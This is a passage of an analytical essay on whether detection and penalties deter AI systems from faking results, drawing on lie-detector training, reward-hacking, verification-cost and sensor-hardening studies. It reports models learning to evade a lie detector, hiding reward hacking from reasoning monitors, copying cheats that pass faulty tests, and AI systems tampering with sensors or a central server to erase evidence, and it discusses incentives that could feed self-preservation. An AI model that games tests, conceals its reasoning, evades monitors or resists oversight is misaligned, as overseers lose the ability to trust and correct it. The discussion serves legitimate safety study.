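If the detector caught lies at random with probability s, a lie would score 2 − 3s on average. Telling the truth would then score higher whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies. At 70% detection, the average lie would score −0.1.

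Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies, one training method, reinforcement learning on the models' own answers, produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. The models learned which kinds of lie the detector missed, so it caught a far smaller share of their new lies than of the original ones. Su's theorem assumes that this kind of adaptation doesn't happen.

Punishing lies made the model either honest or evasive, depending on how many lies the detector missed. With a better detector, which caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the training data then contained too few undetected lies for the model to learn from.

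Lying also stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates when the training method used a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts. Penalising a model for straying far from its original, honest behaviour helped too. When Cundy and Gleave weakened that penalty while using a detector that caught roughly 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest penalty, every answer began with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest".

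The evasive models could still be detected. Many of their lies scored just below the detector's threshold but much higher than honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Developers would have to know to check for this, however, because at the original threshold the training would appear to have worked.

These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave used only one set of conversations. They found no clear trend with model size. They expect lie detectors to be more accurate on larger models, but also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples of successful lies. The detection rate needed for honesty could therefore rise or fall as models become more capable.

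### Fewer words about cheating, more cheating

Punishment can also change what a model admits. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent as before.

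If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks were still mentioned openly. But anyone who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had become more common.

The result supports the more worrying of Christiano's two possibilities, but only for penalties on a model's written reasoning. These punish the model for mentioning a shortcut, so it can avoid them by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. Developers might expect punishing only the shortcut to work better.

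A model penalised only for its final actions can still learn to conceal its reward hacking in its reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which a model trained this way did so, and kept doing so in new tasks.

### Copying a cheat that failed

People often learn from seeing others punished. Vaid studied whether AI agents do the same, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

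Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated too.

Many agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, but because the line mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, we can't tell how much the penalty contributed.

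A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test. The agents also had little to lose by copying it, because correct code failed the test and the automatic labels marked failing code as rejected, so an honest agent usually faced rejection too. Vaid's results therefore don't show what would happen if honest work succeeded and cheating led to a real loss.

They also don't settle Christiano's fork, because Vaid did no training. The agents responded only to what they had just read, and the effect didn't last long. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

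Warnings reduced cheating more than rejection did. When an unlabeled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate, naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating, reduced that to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test instead. The other models had the same opportunity and faced the same threat of punishment, but the threat did not keep them from cheating. The difference is probably that Opus 5.5's training made it averse to faking.

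### What does an AI system have to lose?

Volkswagen had factories, customers and a share price to protect, but an AI system may have nothing comparable. In training, a penalty can work even if the model has nothing to lose, because it changes the model directly. But developers can penalize only the fakes they find, and the penalties can teach the model to evade detection. Once a company deploys the model, exposing a fake may not change the model unless someone retrains it.

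Deterrence in use requires a system that cares about what happens later. Su proves a version of this for an agent that chooses between working hard and slacking. Suppose working hard leaves the agent 10 better off on every task, while slacking leaves it 15 better off once, after which its owner ends the arrangement and it gets nothing more. If the agent values each future task at a fraction δ of the one before it, working hard is worth:

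10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

This is at least 15 when δ is at least one third. An agent with no future has a δ of zero, so it takes the 15. The calculation assumes that the owner always notices slacking and never punishes an honest failure, which makes deterrence look more effective than it would be otherwise.

Su suggests giving long-lived agents something to lose by letting good records earn them more computing power, wider permissions and a longer future. In simulations, this cut the gaming rate from 33.3% to 11.5%, but Su had programmed the simulated agents to respond to incentives. In 240 runs with real language models, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. Giving them more resources on the hardest tasks raised success from 60% to 100%, but this doesn't show that the models were working to earn those resources.

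How much a system stands to lose depends on its motives. If it has only picked up habits that scored well in training, it may never consider what happens if it is caught. If it seeks reward, it has a reason to avoid any fake that people might later discover and mark down, but also a reason to stop them from discovering the fake or changing the mark.

A system with long-term goals of its own has the most to lose from being caught, because retraining could change those goals and shutdown would prevent it from pursuing them. Deterrence should work very well on such a system as long as it thinks people might catch it and could still retrain it or shut it down. But its good behaviour would depend on that threat, and developers could easily mistake that behaviour for honesty.

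A system that values its permissions and its future has a reason to resist losing them, and giving it more to lose strengthens that reason. Su accepts that a scheme of this kind has to limit incentives for self-preservation. Companies also replace their models often, and a system that expects to be replaced soon has little future to lose.

Penalties can instead fall on the company that builds or runs the system. A fine may not deter a model, but it gives the company a reason to pay for independent checks and to withdraw a model that fails them. This works only if the fine is large and likely enough to affect the company's decisions, unlike the fines carmakers had learned to expect before 2015.

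## Can checking keep up with faking?

Whether detection deters faking depends on how the chance of getting caught changes as AI grows more capable. In the model from "When is faking the cheaper option?", faking is worthwhile when the effort it saves exceeds p(V + L), where p is the chance that the evaluator catches a fake. Greater capability can lower p even if the fakes get no better. Suppose a company's reviewers have time to check 100 pieces of work a month and catch every fake they check. If the company's AI systems produce 200 pieces a month, p is 50%. If they produce 2,000, p is 5%. With the starting numbers, a system that gets caught is 200 worse off, so the average loss from faking falls from 100 to 10. Faking saves 60, so it becomes worthwhile.

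To keep p at 50%, the company would have to check ten times as much work. Whether it can do that depends on the *verification cost*, the cost to an evaluator of establishing whether an outcome is real.

### The cost of vouching for a strategy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this cost. For each task, they compare what it costs to have AI do the work with what it costs to have a person check it:

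cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out / expert's experience

A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than the amount budgeted for it. A long wait for the outcome adds to that cost, because whoever vouches for the work stays responsible until the outcome is known. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often judge how a plan will turn out without waiting.

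Suppose the wage is 100, experience is 10 and the budget for checking is 500. One task is to fix a program, and tests clearly show within a day whether the fix works. The other is to write a business strategy, which takes 1,000 days to succeed or fail. Both have a difficulty of 2,000, and knowledge stays at 1.

| Computing power | Cost to automate either task | Cost to verify the fix | Cost to verify the strategy |
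|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 | 10,000 |

When computing power is at 10, people do both tasks. At 100, the company gives both to AI but can afford to check only the fix. More computing power makes the strategy even cheaper to write but no cheaper to check.

Catalini and colleagues use the two costs to sort all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
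|---|---|---|
| **Cheaper to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Cheaper to leave to people** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing power rises from 10 to 100, the fix moves from the artisan zone to the safe zone, and the strategy from the tacit zone to the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the companies keep the profits while other people bear much of the harm. The result is "counterfeit utility", work that uses real resources and scores well on the measures without giving people what they wanted. The term covers both faking and neglect of whatever nobody measures. Catalini and colleagues describe tasks with slow results, such as corporate strategy, as "dangerously easy to fake".

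They calculate the amount of counterfeit work as:

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × AI labour

Suppose alignment is 0.9, so that a tenth of unchecked work is counterfeit. If AI does 1,000 units of work and people verify 60% of it, 40 of the 400 unchecked units are counterfeit. If AI does 10,000 units and people verify 30%, 700 of the 7,000 unchecked units are counterfeit. But verified work also rises, from 600 units to 3,000, so people could still be better off overall, as Hanson would point out.

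The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply enough, minus the share that people can afford to check. The runaway risk zone contains the tasks that AI can do but people can't afford to check, and it can contain tasks even when the gap is negative. If AI can do 40% of tasks and people can check 50%, but only 30% are in both groups, the gap is −10 points and the zone contains 10% of tasks. If AI's share then rises to 80% and the overlap to 45%, while people can still check 50%, the gap is 30 points and the zone contains 35% of tasks.

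Checking may also get more expensive. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, and AI is taking that work over. In a simplified version of the model, experience in the economy eventually becomes proportional to the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice. Halving that time eventually halves experience and doubles the cost of every check. Experts who correct AI's work also produce records that help train AI to do more of it.

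Companies and governments can counteract this trend. If better monitoring showed within 40 days whether the strategy was working, verifying it would cost 400, which is within the budget. Strict liability for harm would give companies a reason to raise the budget.

The model has not been tested against data, and its gap widens largely because of its assumptions. Computing power appears in the formula for doing work but not the one for checking it, so in the model, progress in AI can widen the gap but can't narrow it. Leaving computing power out of the checking formula is reasonable only if people do the checking. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes human checking time as "fixed by biology".

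Catalini and colleagues extend the model to let a company replace the expert with an AI reviewer whose cost falls as computing power grows. If reviewing the strategy costs 20,000 divided by computing power, it costs 200 when computing power is 100, and verification looks affordable. But the AI reviewer can't observe the next 1,000 days either. If it also has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the strategy, the company gains confidence without gaining much safety. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared blind spots do a lot of damage, but they don't measure how much. Their pessimism about AI checkers depends on that assumption, which Greenblatt's gullible AI reviewers give some support.

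### Forty thousand papers in a month

Scientific publishing is an early example of work becoming easier to produce than to check. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the effort of writing a paper used to act as a filter, because even a plausible paper took expertise and time to produce. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers much easier to verify.

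Suppose researchers submit 1,000 sound papers and 100 unsound ones to a group of journals. Reviewers accept all the sound papers and catch 80% of the unsound ones, so the journals publish 1,020 papers, of which 20, or 2%, are unsound. Now suppose AI makes plausible papers so easy to write that the journals receive 2,000 unsound ones along with the same 1,000 sound ones. If reviewers still catch 80% of the unsound papers, they let 400 through, and 29% of published papers are unsound.

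arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to keep out poor work. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

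Gault (2026) reports that a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time and delaying other people's papers by days or weeks. Many of the unwanted papers had little substance, or covered only part of a study that an author had split into several papers. Most of these are probably genuine work of little value rather than fakes, but moderators still have to read them.

arXiv had already tried penalties. In May, it said it would ban people for a year if they submitted careless AI-written papers. But a ban works only if a moderator spots the paper, and moderators were overwhelmed. The new limit works without anyone judging quality. It also adds a small penalty, because rejected papers count towards the limit and each rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance.

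The limit also burdens honest authors. Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time, rather than the amount of science people are doing, now determines how much research enters the record each month. The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can avoid it by taking turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Anyone who wants to post convincing fakes can still post two a month.

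Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of bogus papers, can keep using unreliable systems however good the best ones become. Ma also argues that a better writing system lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to check each one separately. The number of papers would matter much less with a reliable AI checker, because a journal could run as many copies of it as authors run of an AI writer. But Ma cites tests in which AI found too few of the serious errors in manuscripts to be a useful filter.

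Ma proposes making papers easier to check by having authors publish a "blueprint" with each one, a diagram that connects every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Reviewers could then examine one connection without reconstructing the whole argument from the text. If a blueprint takes its author ten hours and saves an hour for each of 30 readers, it saves 20 hours overall. Ma hasn't yet tested whether blueprints save any time, and accepts that people could fabricate them too. The idea comes from a planning tool for proofs in Lean, where a computer can check every part of the diagram, but most of science has no equivalent check.

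### Why a fake proof fails

In mathematics, AI can make honest work much easier without making fakes easier to pass off. To prove a theorem in Lean, the language of Alpöge's Riemann proof, an author states it precisely and supplies the steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic.

For example, an author can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n. They add up to 2(m + n), which is even, so the proof passes. But an author can't prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always odd. The numbers 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 add up to 2(m + n + 1), which is even, and no series of valid steps leads to the opposite conclusion. Even a far more intelligent author would fail, and confident language wouldn't help, because the kernel checks only the logic.

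So if a theorem is stated correctly, the only way to get a proof past a sound checker is to prove the theorem. Greater capability makes real proofs easier to produce but doesn't help fake ones pass, which is the opposite of the argument's prediction. Evaluators don't have to be as clever as the system they are checking, or understand how it found the proof. Catalini and colleagues accept this. They call such cases "easy verification" and put them in the safe zone.

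There are still some ways to cheat. An author could assume the theorem instead of proving it, but Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on. The kernel might contain a bug, so important proofs are worth running through several independently written checkers. An AI system that controlled the computer running the checker could forge the result, so evaluators should run the checker on a computer the system can't reach.

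People can also prove theorems about software, because a program is a precise set of instructions. This used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it, but AI systems that can write proofs should greatly reduce the labour needed.

In mathematics, AI has already made checking easier. Experts had to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to check it, but Claude translated it into code that a computer can check. This counts against the assumption that AI makes work easier to do but not easier to check. Nobody has to trust Claude, because an ordinary program checks the code.

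### An empty list is always in order

A computer can check a proof, but somebody still has to decide whether the theorem matches what people wanted. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker such as Lean will accept the proof. The company also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

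An AI system rewarded for writing programs that are proved to meet their requirements might exploit a missing requirement just as it would exploit a weak test. If the system also writes the requirements, it can choose ones that are easy to satisfy. An evaluator therefore has to read the requirements carefully, but this is usually much less work than reading the program and its proof. The requirements for sorting fit on two lines, while a program and its proof can run to thousands of lines. But for a large program such as a web browser, the requirements could themselves be long and hard to get right.

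A theorem can also be much narrower than it sounds. Suppose an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program calculates the right answer. Someone who read only that the system had "verified" the program might easily assume that the proof did both.

Most of the outcomes people care about are even harder to state as theorems. A proof that the police software in Washington adds up crime reports correctly wouldn't show that victims had called the police or that officers had chosen the right categories. Information about the world has to come from witnesses and sensors, and an AI system may be able to tamper with those.

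### A hundred cameras and one server

ARC considers whether people could protect their sensors so well that tampering would be harder than doing the task. In the cost model, this means keeping F above R. Faking would then never be worthwhile, even if the evaluator could never catch it.

People could install many overlapping sensors, study how each might fail, and hire others to try to fool the sensors. ARC finds it hard to imagine even a human rebellion today succeeding without leaving a trace. AI systems could also help design and test the sensors. Any systems that might tamper with them would then be competing against all the other AI systems, so humans wouldn't have to match the most capable system by themselves.

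The defenders' job may be easier than reliably detecting a rebellion. They only need to judge whether a particular set of recorded actions might involve tampering, and they can reject anything that looks odd without a good reason. Many of the most frightening plans involve building a separate AI agent to do the tampering, and people can watch for that. But a strict standard would also reject some good plans for being unusual, which would give a company in a hurry a reason to relax it.

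ARC also discusses the more modest goal of making sensors too robust for a system to corrupt by accident. Tampering would then require a deliberate attempt, and people might be able to detect the attempt inside the system even if they couldn't recognise its effects. ARC thinks both parts look difficult. A system that plans successful tampering may be no better at distinguishing tampering from honest success than a system that only predicts what the cameras will show.

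One of ARC's main worries about hardening sensors is that a reading is whatever ends up in a data set in a data centre, so AI systems that seized the data centre could erase any evidence the sensors had recorded. Suppose the real task takes 80 units of effort and corrupting 100 cameras takes one unit each. Faking the result camera by camera would take 100 units, more than doing the task. But if all the cameras send their pictures to one server, and breaking into it takes 10 units, faking takes only 10 units and the other 99 cameras add no protection.

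ARC also finds it "really scary" to imagine a world where the most capable AI systems all want to tamper with the sensors and only the defenders' greater physical power stops them. Such a world seems unstable, since a mistaken assumption or an outside shock could end that advantage. ARC admits that this unease is vague and that careful study of the risks might resolve it. But hardening sensors doesn't change the argument's fifth premise, because the systems still have no aversion to faking. If the defences failed, they might fail suddenly after years of success, as in Christiano's second story.

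The strength of the defences needed depends on the task. When greater capability makes honest work easier, R falls, and a moderately secure sensor may be enough to keep F above it. When a physical limit holds R at 80, the defenders have to keep F above 80 against increasingly capable systems, which they can do only if their own methods improve at a similar rate. Sensors are therefore hardest to protect on tasks where R stays high.

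### What can developers rule out?

Developers also need to know whether their models would tamper with anything important if given the chance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests.

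Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of serious harm from misaligned models was low, partly because the models are unlikely to be very capable of doing harm covertly. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined this case in October. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic's safeguards and training gave them less reassurance. They didn't think the evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

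This reason matters more than the rating for a question about trends. As models improve, their limited capability offers less protection, so developers will need stronger evidence from their checks to support the same conclusion.

The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which instead examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's work either.

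## Could a whole society's indicators be faked?

In both of Christiano's stories, people lose control of their society while its indicators still look good. Faking indicators on that scale would take far more than rewriting a test file, because growth, crime, health and well-being each have several measures and everyone lives with the real outcomes. Governments were faking statistics long before AI could, and their record is the best evidence on whether this can happen.

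### Growth seen from space

In 1937 a Soviet census found millions fewer people than the government expected, partly because of the famine earlier in the decade. The state executed the civil servants in charge. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives this as an extreme example of what can happen to statistics without democratic checks. It summarises an article of the same name by the economist Luis Martinez (2022), who looked for a subtler kind of faking in GDP, the total value of what an economy produces.

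Martinez compared official GDP growth with the growth of night-time light in satellite images of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Economic activity tends to produce light, and a government can't easily change what another country's satellite records. He used the *elasticity* of GDP with respect to light, the percentage rise in GDP that goes with a 1% rise in light, because light doesn't translate directly into money.

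Suppose night-time light grows by 10% in both a democracy and an autocracy. If the democracy reports GDP growth of 3% and the autocracy reports 4.05%, the autocracy has claimed 35% more growth for the same increase in light. Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about this much, reporting true growth of 2% as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49% over 20 years would appear to have grown by 70%.

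Autocracies still reported more growth for the same light after Martinez accounted for economic structure, level of development and many other characteristics. The gap was larger where governments had stronger incentives to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he adds that autocracies don't inflate figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. They mainly inflate public investment and government consumption, which no third party validates. Deliberate faking would explain this pattern, but it wouldn't arise just because autocracies produced less light per unit of output.

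But night lights are a rough measure. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, found that the elasticity between light and GDP varies with the period, the satellite, and the size and urbanity of the areas compared. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP has kept growing. Gibson and colleagues also reanalysed the country data from the 2012 study that made night lights popular among economists. Once they no longer attributed worldwide year-to-year changes to light, the share of the variation in GDP that light explained fell from 77% to 21%.

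They mainly criticize taking an elasticity from one setting and applying it in another, often from whole countries to small districts. Martinez compares countries with countries, so he avoids the worst of this problem. Random errors should also partly cancel out across 184 countries, but a systematic difference would be more serious. If autocracies built cities in ways that produced less light per unit of output, for example, some of the apparent exaggeration could be real growth.

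The average is also a poor guide to any single country. China is an autocracy whose official statistics are widely doubted. Yet in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018) used night lights to weight other economic indicators and got results consistent with growth above the official rate.

Democracies are not a perfectly honest baseline either. Chan and co-authors used night lights to study exaggeration by democracies and found that overstating growth by about 1% preceded a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters intending to support the government. If democracies overstate growth, Martinez's figure measures only the extra exaggeration in autocracies. For instance, if democracies overstated growth by 5%, the total overstatement in autocracies would be about 42%.

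Publicity may discourage cities from exaggerating their GDP. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks cities by reported GDP and by night-time light. A city ranked 30th by GDP but 40th by light looks suspicious. Cities exaggerated less where social media articles gave specific GDP data, but there was no similar link for articles without such data. This is only a correlation, but a specific number is plausibly easier to challenge than a vague claim of success.

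The night-lights evidence supports both sides of the argument about faking. Governments seem to inflate indicators where checks are weak, but an independent physical measure can expose them. Detection was slow, though, since Martinez published nine years after the last year in his data.

### Thirteen days off the wait

Researchers can estimate how much of the improvement in English hospital waiting times was real. In 2000 the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital admission, starting at 18 months and falling in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results and could fire the managers of hospitals that did badly.

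English hospitals apparently did a good deal of real work to meet these targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same health policy until 1999 but didn't adopt the targets. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, from roughly 94, and admissions rose by 11%. Propper and colleagues found no fall in emergency admissions or rise in death rates.

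Hospitals could also shorten the official list without treating anyone. They could suspend patients, by moving them to a deferred list as medically unready or unable to attend, or remove them altogether. Both have legitimate uses, since some patients are too ill for surgery and others get treated elsewhere. But hospitals used both more when they were under pressure. For each additional percentage point of patients about to exceed the target, an average hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter, removed 14 more and suspended 8 more. By this rough count, treatment accounted for 40 of the 62 extra patients who left the list, or about 65%.

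Propper and colleagues doubt that the suspensions and removals did much harm, because the quality of care didn't measurably fall. But their quality measures cover only patients treated in hospital. They acknowledge that someone removed from a list may never have received that treatment, in which case any harm would be missing from the data.

A less favourable account, *Space, place and (waiting) time*, reports that hospital activity hardly increased and that hospitals met the targets by treating the longest-waiting patients ahead of more urgent ones. The disagreement about activity is smaller than it looks, because much of the 11% reflects a decline in Scottish admissions that England avoided. English admissions levelled off, then rose towards the end of the period. On urgent patients, Propper and colleagues found no link between pressure from the targets and the share admitted within two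 weeks.

The answer also depends on when the wait is counted from. The official wait began when a specialist decided to admit the patient, after the patient had already waited to see the specialist and perhaps had tests. If a hospital takes 30 days longer to reach that decision but cuts the time from decision to admission by 30 days, the official wait falls by 30 days and the patient's total wait stays the same.

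Official waiting times for hip and knee replacements seem to have improved without patients being treated any sooner. Marques, Noble and colleagues (2014), in *Disclosing Total Waiting Times for Joint Replacement*, linked inpatient and outpatient records for operations between 2006 and 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but the total time from first referral to surgery did not fall. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer being prepared for the list.

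A two-week target for seeing a specialist about suspected breast cancer had a similar result. *Effect of the UK government's 2-week target on waiting times* studied women in southeast England before and after the target took effect in April 1999. Women seen after that date saw a specialist sooner but then waited longer for treatment, so the total wait barely changed. Hospitals may have moved staff to the stage the target measured, without falsifying anything.

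### What everyone can see

A society has defences that a single evaluator lacks. For example, people don't need statistics to know that they are hungry, ill or waiting for an operation. If official figures show falling prices while everyone pays more for bread, people will stop believing them. This may be one reason the autocracies in Martinez's study seem to exaggerate growth rather than invent a boom during a collapse.

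Societies also have many measures of the same outcome, and some are much harder to fake than others:

| Outcome | Easier to fake | Harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Government spending | Trade that both countries record; light at night |
| Less crime | Categories of theft | Homicides; surveys of victims |
| Better health | Official waiting times | Deaths; time from referral to treatment |
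| Well-being | Answers to a happiness survey | Suicides; emigration |

Well-being is the hardest indicator to check, because no outside record can confirm people's answers when a survey asks how satisfied they are. An AI adviser that taught its users to expect less might raise their scores without improving their lives. Suicide and emigration rates can reveal severe unhappiness, but they can't show whether most people's lives are good.

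Finally, a society contains people who gain by exposing a fraud. Opposition parties want to embarrass the government, journalists want a story, and investors can profit by discovering that a company or country is weaker than it looks. When a manager reviews an AI system's code, by contrast, there may be nobody else looking for what the manager missed.

None of these defences always works. People starving in the Soviet famine knew it was happening, but they couldn't tell from their own hunger how many others had died, and the state suppressed the census that could have shown this. Democracies have opposition parties and a free press, yet Chan's results suggest their governments can still gain support after exaggerating growth.

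### If AI systems run the measures

Highly capable AI could weaken each of these defences. Having many measures or checks helps only if they can fail separately. If three agencies measure growth in different ways but all rely on the same AI system, that system could corrupt all three figures.

Even satellite images depend on software. Gibson and colleagues explain that the older satellites drifted in their orbits, that changes in their sensors' amplification weren't recorded, and that the satellites weren't calibrated against one another. Somebody has to correct for these problems before comparing one year with another. If AI systems both make the corrections and compile the GDP figures, the images are an independent check only if someone keeps the raw data and can process it separately.

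Direct experience is harder to corrupt, but people still have to interpret it. A persuasive system couldn't convince a hungry person that they had eaten, though it might convince them that the shortage was local, temporary or a foreign government's fault. People also learn about most of their society from other people and the media. If AI systems write the news and advise voters, each person may believe that their bad experience is an exception.

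Some harms are also too small or too slow to notice. Taking £10 from each of 60 million people raises £600 million, but no victim has much reason to investigate. Asbestos can cause cancer decades after exposure, so good health figures today don't show that today's buildings are safe. An AI system wouldn't need to fake anything while such a harm was developing.

Rivals can remain useful as a check if they have their own AI systems and those systems don't cooperate with the ones they are checking. But if rivals constantly accuse one another of fraud and the public can't follow the evidence, a true accusation may have no more effect than a false one.

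These are reasons faking could become easier, but they aren't evidence that it will. To fool a whole society for long, AI systems would need to control many measures, influence what people believe, and have no effective rivals. Faking a single task takes much less, so evidence that models cheat on benchmarks gives only limited support to the claim about societies.

### Richer, with less influence

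People could also lose control while every indicator is accurate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and voting and consumer choice may also lose influence.

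Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people earn 60 in wages. Twenty years later it produces 1,000, and people earn 120 in wages. If the population hasn't changed, wages per person have doubled. But wages have fallen from 60% of the total to 12%, so a government that taxes all income at the same rate gets only 12% of its revenue from them. People might be better fed, healthier and more satisfied than ever, even though the government needs them much less.

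Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it in others. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and changes in culture affect how people vote and spend. They argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible without a sudden takeover or a coordinated plan by AI systems. Christiano's answer to Hanson similarly allowed that people could grow richer while losing influence relative to AI.

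Catalini and colleagues fear an economy full of counterfeit work, where the measures look good but people don't get what they want. Gradual disempowerment is very different, because people can get what they want for a long time. The danger is that they may not be able to insist on it later.

Critics reply that people would still own the AI systems. In the example, the other 880 units belong to somebody, presumably shareholders. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, influence passes from workers to owners, which could be very bad for most people but isn't a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore requires a further premise, such as that owners who overrule their AI systems would be driven bankrupt by competitors, which would leave owners with little control over those systems.

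Another objection is that well-aligned AI advisers would warn people in time. They might, but a warning isn't always enough. A company could understand that handing decisions to AI reduces human influence overall and still do it because its competitors have. Governments can solve such problems with binding rules, as they often do with pollution, so the outcome depends on whether people act while they still have enough influence to make and enforce them.

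Influence doesn't depend only on economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and governments spend a great deal on them. But this is weaker evidence about a world where hardly anyone works, because today's pensioners live in states that still depend on human workers, officials and soldiers.

### Telling the two apart

Accurate indicators of prosperity can't show who is in control, and faked ones can hide both poverty and a loss of control. Observers would therefore need to track the quality of the indicators separately from human influence. Some observations would help to distinguish the possibilities:

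| Observation | If prosperity is faked | If it is real but people are losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between measures that AI can influence and measures it can't | Grows | Stays small |
| Reported gains | Largest where outsiders can't check | Also appear where outsiders can check |
| Surprise inspections of homes, hospitals and factories | Find less than the records show | Mostly match the records |
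| Share of income and tax revenue that comes from human work | Could rise or fall | Falls |
| Human decisions that AI systems or their operators oppose | May or may not take effect | Take effect less often |

A growing gap between measures is probably the most useful sign of faking, but it can have innocent causes. For example, more efficient street lamps could reduce light while the economy grows. Observers would need a comparison group, as Martinez had with democracies and Propper and colleagues had with Scotland.

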